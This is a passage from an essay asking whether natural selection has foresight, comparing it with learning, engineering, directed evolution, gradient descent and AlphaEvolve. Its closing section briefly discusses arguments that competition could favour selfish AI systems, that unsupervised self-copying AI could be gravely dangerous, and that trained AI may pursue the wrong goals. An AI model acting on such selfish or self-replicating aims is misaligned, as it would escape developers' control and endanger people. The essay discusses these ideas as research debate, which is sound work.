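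A second experiment shows how selection could favour future flexibility without predicting anything. The researchers started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra repeat, reduced the population size thirtyfold and allowed only 24 hours for each change. The first change required a working gene, which most lineages got by losing the extra repeat. This worked as well at that point as gaining two more, but every lineage that lost the repeat died out at the next change. Descendants of the lineages that had reached three extra repeats survived, and after ten changes the lineages had eight on average.

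An observer could have predicted that removing the repeat would harm the first group of lineages, but selection could only eliminate them after they had failed. The repeats raised f because a larger share of mutations switched the bacteria between the two forms, but the slips occurred regardless of which form a lineage needed next.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where the researchers worked, described the result more boldly. It said in its press release *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) that the findings challenge the view that evolution operates without foresight. The experiment supports Rainey's more careful wording in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025). He calls natural selection "fundamentally blind" and says that the evolved mechanisms only seem to confer foresight.

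Barnett and colleagues call their set-up contrived because they strictly enforced the death and replacement of lineages. Without replacement, all four groups would have died out early. They think such conditions are probably uncommon in nature. However, they think disease-causing bacteria may face something similar when they have to keep changing to escape the immune system. Many of these bacteria have highly mutable repeats in genes that affect how they interact with their host.

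### What evolution can learn from the past

Bacteria that switch between the same two forms are reusing an old solution. Learning can also help with new problems. A student who has practised addition can add two numbers that never appeared in the exercises, because the same rule applies. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry compare evolution with learning. They argue that evolution can similarly pick up regularities in past environments, and that these regularities then affect which new variants are likely to arise.

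Suppose a four-legged species has lived through periods that favoured longer legs and periods that favoured shorter ones, but legs of equal length have always been best. If a separate gene controls the length of each leg, and one animal in 100,000 has a mutation that lengthens a given leg by the right amount, only one in 10²⁰ will have all four mutations at once. If a single gene controls all four legs, one animal in 100,000 will have the right change. Lineages with the shared gene will have adapted faster each time the best length changed. Their descendants can also quickly reach a length that none of their ancestors had.

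Barnett and colleagues cite computer simulations that support the general idea. Simulated populations repeatedly faced the same set of varying goals and became better at reaching them because mutation more readily produced forms that had been useful before. Experiments on proteins suggest that the benefit can extend to a new task. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes one in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a different colour. The proteins from the first stage folded better and evolved the new colour faster.

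All this works only if the future resembles the past in the relevant respect. The new colour, for example, still required a protein that folded properly. If the four-legged animal moved somewhere that favoured long hind legs and short front ones, the shared gene would hinder adaptation, because every mutation that lengthened one pair would lengthen the other. The no-free-lunch theorems lead to the same condition for any search.

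The bacteria also had an advantage that did not depend on repeating the past exactly. Lineages that switched out of the mat-forming state by gaining or losing repeats had picked up an additional mutation in 19 of 91 cases, compared with 10 of 167 for other kinds of switch. Some of the additional mutations affected how the cells moved and were probably useful. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the repeats let a lineage make the necessary switch early, which left more time for other helpful mutations to spread.

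Learning in this sense requires only a record of what worked. Like lenses, the shared leg gene became common because it helped earlier generations. This required no prediction of what would happen with separate genes.

### Animals and people who look ahead

Some organisms make predictions, and their behaviour affects which genes spread. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* argues that biologists have overlooked short-term goals inside organisms because they were arguing about long-term goals outside them. On this view, organisms can harness random changes and reorganise their genomes, or the way they use their genes, to meet a challenge. Noble and Noble conclude that organisms partly direct evolution, but they accept that evolution itself "may have no foresight" and do not attribute prediction to natural selection.

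How far organisms direct evolution depends on how much of what they do has lasting effects on their descendants. For Noble and Noble, these effects include epigenetic changes, which alter how cells use genes but usually leave the DNA sequence unchanged. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, say that such changes may pass to offspring for one or two generations but do not generally become permanent. This makes them a weak basis for long-term adaptation.

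Behaviour can have a more lasting influence. Simon and Hessen describe a feedback loop in which animals alter their surroundings, and the altered surroundings then affect which animals survive and reproduce. The herding peoples in Seger's example kept cows and goats because they expected to benefit from them. This made the ability to digest milk useful, and mutations for it spread. The herders' foresight about food is part of the explanation, but they did not foresee the genetic change.

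*Evolution sees* goes further and claims that evolution is no longer blind. It argues that once animals had brains, females could use predictions to choose their mates, so "the selection process literally involved making predictions". Engineers later brought foresight into variation too, by designing new variants instead of waiting for them to arise.

This is plainly true of breeding, where a person's prediction can decide which animals reproduce. A female bird that chooses a healthy mate may also be predicting something, in a limited way. But her preference could have evolved without anyone predicting its effects, if females with similar preferences left more descendants. If hunters started shooting the males she finds attractive, selection would begin to work against her preference only after they had killed some.

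The essay answers the objection that a process involving many predictors may not itself predict, since a whole need not share the properties of its parts, by arguing that large groups usually predict better than any of their members. That is often true when everyone is predicting the same thing, such as the weight of an ox. It doesn't answer the objection here, because each bird is choosing a father only for her own chicks.

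The psychologist Donald Campbell took almost the opposite position, arguing that even scientists go blindly whenever they go beyond what they already know. Gary Cziko illustrates this with a man looking for a light switch in a dark room. Touching the wall and finding the moulding each narrow the search, but he still has to grope. *Evolution sees* objects that this makes "blind" mean "not omniscient", and that astronomers are not blind just because they cannot see the far side of the moon. The objection is fair. An engineer who tries the most promising alloy first may still fail, but she chose it because it seemed likely to work, and mutation involves no such choice.

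The essay's clearest example of foresight is people seeing a meteorite heading for the Earth and trying to deflect it. They could do this even though none of their ancestors had survived by deflecting one. Natural selection could favour deflecting meteorites only if some populations had already done it and outlived others that had not.

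## What does foresight add to a search?

People could plan to deflect a meteorite because they can work out where it is going before it arrives. Such prediction lets a search do three things that natural selection cannot: reject options without building them, accept a temporary loss for a later gain, and change several parts at once.

Rejecting options before building them saves trials. Suppose that one design in 10,000 works. An engineer has a model that rules out 99 per cent of the failures but also wrongly rules out 10 per cent of the designs that would have worked, so she never builds those. She has to build about 10,000 designs for each success without the model, and about 112 with it.

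Accepting losses and changing several parts together can save trials, and can also let a search reach designs that step-by-step improvement might never reach. A mechanic can take an engine apart, leaving the car useless for a day, because he expects it to run better afterwards. A species can't do this, because every generation has to survive and breed with the bodies it has.

### The nerve and the retina

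The nerve that controls most of the larynx's muscles shows the disadvantage of searching without foresight. It leaves the brain as part of a larger nerve, runs down into the chest, loops under a large artery near the heart and climbs back up the neck. In fish, the equivalent nerve takes a short route to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries that serve them. As the descendants of fish evolved necks, the heart and its arteries moved down, and the nerve behind the artery became longer. Each small increase in length did an animal almost no harm. But no series of such increases could move the nerve to the other side of the artery, where it would have to grow to take the short route.

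The short route is possible, and fewer than one person in a hundred has it on the right side. In these people, the artery that the nerve normally loops under has developed in a different place, so the nerve runs almost straight to the larynx. The artery then usually passes behind the gullet, where it sometimes makes swallowing difficult. An engineer could shorten the nerve's route without this possibly harmful change to the artery.

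The vertebrate retina is back to front because it forms when an outgrowth of the embryo's brain folds in on itself. An octopus's retina forms from the skin instead. Turning the vertebrate retina round would mean changing the folding, the wiring and the blood supply, and an eye with only one of these changes would probably see worse.

The retina is a weaker example than the nerve, because its arrangement has some uses. The receptors lie close to a rich blood supply and against a layer of pigmented cells that renews their light-sensitive molecules. Some cells also guide light through the layers in front of the receptors. These features may have evolved to compensate for a bad arrangement, and they do not remove the blind spot, but they make it hard to say how much better an engineer's version would be.

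### Crossing a valley without seeing across it

Populations do sometimes get across a dip in fitness. Drift can carry a small population through a shallow one. In an asexual population of N organisms, a new mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about

(e²ˢ − 1) / (e²ᴺˢ − 1)

of spreading to every member. If the mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 316 in a population of 100, compared with 1 in 100 for a harmless mutation. In a population of 1,000, it is about 1 in 24 billion.

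Large populations contain so many mutants that one sometimes acquires the kind of lucky pair of mutations that produced EQU in the Avida experiment. Consider a billion asexual microbes in which a certain harmful mutation occurs once in 100 million births and lowers fitness by 1 per cent. About 1,000 carriers are alive at any time. A second, equally rare mutation that turns the loss into a gain would occur in one of these carriers about once in 100,000 generations. But if the gain also requires a third such mutation, and carriers of the first two are still 1 per cent less fit than normal, the wait rises to about 100 billion generations. Each extra mutation required makes the wait a million times longer, while an engineer can draw three changes almost as easily as two.

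Sex breaks up combinations of genes as well as creating them. If two mutations are harmful alone but raise fitness by 5 per cent together, the pair can spread while rare only if the two genes are close enough that recombination separates them in fewer than about one mating in 20.

Gene duplication can also help a population cross a valley, because one copy can change while the other keeps working. Mutation itself can evolve to suit a recurring problem, as it did in the bacteria that had to keep switching between two forms. But all these routes take populations across valleys that happen to be shallow or narrow, whether or not a higher peak lies beyond, whereas an engineer can choose to cross a deep valley if she expects the result to be worth it.

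### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs one of them. Trying one option does not change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and each turn affects what it can still reach. Demski was responding to Hubinger and colleagues, who count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally, which excludes controllers such as thermostats.

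Optimisation is easier to measure in a selection process, because an observer can compare the output with an option picked at random. A missile takes only one path, so the observer has to decide what would have happened without its guidance.

Demski considers evolution an obvious case of selection because it filters many times over. In several ways, though, it looks more like control. Each generation starts from what the last one left, most possible genomes are out of reach, and nothing brings back an extinct variant. The process has no final output, and every poor variant is a real animal that has to live with its defects. Demski concedes part of this when he says evolution resembles an algorithm that has to perform acceptably while it is still running.

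Both descriptions are accurate, but over different periods. Evolution is selection within a generation, when thousands of variants live under similar conditions and some leave more offspring than others. Over millions of years it resembles control, because a lineage has only one history and an early change, such as the folding of the retina, limits all later ones. Demski suggests that "selection" and "control" may describe kinds of analysis better than kinds of object.

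A process of either kind can have foresight or lack it. A thermostat is a controller without foresight. A chess program is also a controller, since it cannot take back a move, but it has foresight because it chooses each move by first searching through possible continuations in a model of the game.

### Searching in the world and searching in a model

The same search can often be done either by trying the options or by comparing measurements of them. Someone with a lock and a hundred keys can try the keys one by one, or measure the lock and all the keys, find the match on paper and try only that key. Measuring is probably slower for one lock. For 50 locks, each with its own key among the hundred, trying keys takes about 2,500 attempts on average, while measuring takes 150 measurements and 50 attempts, because each key only needs to be measured once. However, a careless measurement can rule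 out the right key, which cannot happen when the person tries it in the lock.

Natural selection is like trying each key in a lock. It is slow, but it doesn't rely on a model that could be wrong about which animals will survive. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as combining trial with foresight. A slow outer process selects by real outcomes, such as death or bankruptcy, and constrains a fast inner process that plans ahead but may be wrong.

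Branwen illustrates the slowness of the outer process with a business whose only feedback is whether it has gone bankrupt. This is one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions, and it does not show which of them were to blame. Across many businesses, good decisions would become more common among the survivors, but only after a great many failures, and only if new businesses closely copied successful ones. Branwen thinks they do not, and that this is why companies hardly evolve. Genes are much easier to copy, but an animal's death likewise does not show which of its genes were at fault.

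Planning can evolve in small steps. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, starts with a thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at 67°F. It runs the heater indefinitely because nothing in it predicts that the reading should rise. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. When he moved the cricket a few inches, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he could repeat this 40 times. A wasp from another colony of the same species took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions.

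Nobody knows what happened in either wasp's brain, as acknowledged in the supplement. The supplement's general argument is still plausible: an animal that learns even a little from failure can overcome more kinds of obstacle, so selection can favour the beginnings of planning long before anything like human thought exists.

The two wasps also illustrate a warning in *Optimisation*, an essay on selective and predictive processes. When something reliably achieves an outcome, it may be predicting how to achieve it, or selection may have shaped it to behave that way. A hacker who breaks into a secure system predicts what will work, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection. An observer who mistakes selection for prediction will expect the behaviour to adjust when circumstances change, but the wasp that inspected its burrow forty times did not adjust. The essay goes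 too far in suggesting that selected things generalise poorly as a rule. In the earlier example of a gene that controls all four legs, past selection prepared animals for leg lengths that none of their ancestors had.

### Is foresight itself blind trial and error?

One reader of that essay asked whether prediction is just internal selection among hypotheses. Donald Campbell proposed something similar in 1960, claiming that blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in Gary Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*). In another chapter, *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, Cziko describes Campbell's view of thought as substitute trial and error.

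A "vicarious selector" makes the substitution possible. It is knowledge that has survived earlier tests and can now eliminate bad options in place of the environment. For example, a skater who knows that thin ice breaks can reject a route across a pond without falling in. Principia Cybernetica Web lists the vicarious selector as one of three basic ideas in Campbell's work. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell later extended explanation by selection beyond biology and knowledge to cases of fit in general.

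The thesis explains where foresight comes from without assuming earlier foresight. For example, the equations engineers would use to deflect a meteorite have survived many tests on other moving bodies.

Critics deny that people produce the ideas blindly. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes two senses of "blind". In the biologists' sense, mutation is blind because it is undirected. In a weaker sense that Campbell later adopted, ideas are blind if they are unjustified, meaning that nobody knows in advance whether they are worthwhile. A scientist's hypotheses are usually unjustified, since she has to test them, but they are directed, because the problem she is working on makes relevant ideas more likely to occur to her. Kronfeldner argues that the two sides mostly agree about such facts and disagree about whether to describe them in Darwinian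 terms.

*The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) defends Campbell with a formula. Let p be the initial probability that an idea occurs to someone, u its final usefulness, and v how well the person knew that usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The idea's creativity is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v),

and the idea is blind to the extent that v is low. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores 0.41. If the person had known its usefulness much better, with v = 0.9, it would score only 0.08. It follows that very creative ideas have to be fairly blind, but only because the formula defines creativity that way. An engineer who calculates that her bridge will stand makes it less creative by this measure, and she also avoids building a bridge that falls down.

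Gabora (2013) makes a different objection, using Picasso's *Guernica*. Each sketch affected the criteria by which Picasso judged the next, so selection could not act on the sketches as it does on members of one generation. Criteria change in evolution too, as they do for the lizards with three throat colours. But the lizards alive in any one season compete with each other under much the same conditions, unlike sketches made one after another.

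Campbell's thesis best explains how people acquire their models and what they do when those models no longer guide them. But even if every idea occurred to an engineer blindly, her search would still differ from a species'. She could discard bad ideas in seconds without harming anyone, work through intermediate designs that would not function, and change ten parts in one drawing.

### Who proposes the variants and who sets the criterion

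Foresight can shape the variants in a search, the criterion for choosing between them, or both. Boudry and Friederich make this distinction in *The Selfish Machine?* and treat guidance in evolution as a matter of degree. At one end of the scale, nobody chooses what survives. Domestication begins where people control which animals reproduce. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates, and animals that escape and breed without human control have gone feral.

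Boudry and Friederich think that guiding selection has larger consequences than directing variation. Breeders have produced both meek dogs and fighting dogs by choosing which animals to breed from, without directing any mutations. They are right about which traits a search favours, but the source of variants greatly affects how quickly the search progresses and how far it can get.

Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, applies a human criterion to random mutations, a method that chemists call directed evolution. In 1993 she and Keqin Chen reported that they had adapted subtilisin E, an enzyme that breaks down proteins, to a solvent in which it normally works badly:

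1. They introduced random mutations into the enzyme's gene.
2. They had bacteria make the resulting variants.
3. They tested how well the variants worked in the solvent.
4. They used the best as the starting point for the next round.

In a mixture containing 60 per cent solvent, the final version was 256 times as efficient as the natural enzyme. "Directed" here refers to the test. Chemists who use the method have a saying that "you get what you screen for".

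The number of possible mutations still limits the search. Subtilisin E has 275 amino acids, so it has 5,225 variants with one amino acid substituted, about 13.6 million with two and about 23.5 billion with three. A laboratory that can test a few thousand variants per round cannot search the triple substitutions without some way of predicting which are promising.

The changes made in training a neural network are also directed. Engineers choose a loss function, which measures the network's errors, and gradient descent calculates how to adjust each number in the network to reduce those errors. Readers of *Optimisation* disagreed about whether gradient descent counts as selective. One pointed out that it has no pool of competing candidates, and another replied that, like natural selection, it works locally and with very little foresight.

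The two readers were talking about different parts of the search. Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss to choose how to vary the network. If the network has a million adjustable numbers, a small step straight down the slope reduces the loss about 1,250 times as much, on average, as a step of the same length along a random line, even when the random step goes in the better of its two directions. But the slope predicts only the effect of a small step. It doesn't show whether a short climb would lead to a much deeper valley, so variation can be directed with almost no foresight.

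AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is closer to the engineer. It uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, runs and automatically scores each new version, and bases further proposals on the good ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The models have learned from existing code which changes tend to make sense, so their proposals are not blind, and they can alter several lines together. AlphaEvolve still scores each version by running it, so a plausible but useless proposal fails.

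Later in 2025 the company Sakana AI released a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, which discards a proposal without running it if it is too close to an earlier one. ShinkaEvolve found a record-breaking way of packing circles into a square after only about 150 trials.

| Process | Source of variants | Criterion | Can it accept a loss for a predicted gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution in the wild | Blind mutation and recombination | Survival and reproduction | No |
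| Arnold's enzymes | Random mutation | A chemist's test | Only if the chemist decides to |
| Gradient descent | A step down the calculated slope | A loss function that people choose | No |
| AlphaEvolve | A language model's proposals | A scoring program that people write | To a limited extent, when a proposal changes several parts at once |
| An engineer | Ideas that she expects to work | Her own or her client's requirements | Yes |

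### Why writers on AI compare training with evolution

Writers on AI are interested in natural selection because it is a mindless optimiser that has produced minds. *The Road to Wanting* uses it to explain why optimisation without foresight might repeatedly produce systems that act as though they want things. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that competition will favour selfish AI systems, as natural selection often favours selfish animals.

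Boudry and Friederich reply that domestication is a better comparison as long as developers decide which systems to copy and which to discard. They accept that domesticated systems could still be unsafe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, and they agree that systems that copied themselves without supervision could be a grave danger.

Others expect AI abilities to leap ahead suddenly, as human abilities did once culture began to accumulate. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. A brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the genome. Before culture, death erased nearly everything an animal had learned. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances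 about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers do not discard the results of billions of learning steps before each small change to the design, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate.

Pope allows that AI could advance very quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research. He also rejects the common argument that people's use of contraception is evidence that a trained AI will pursue the wrong goals in new surroundings. Modern people have each learned from the modern world since birth, so they are not Stone Age people who have moved to a new environment.

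These are good reasons not to use human history to forecast the speed of AI progress or the behaviour of a particular model. They don't refute the narrower claim that a search without foresight can produce something that has foresight, as natural selection did when it produced the human brain.
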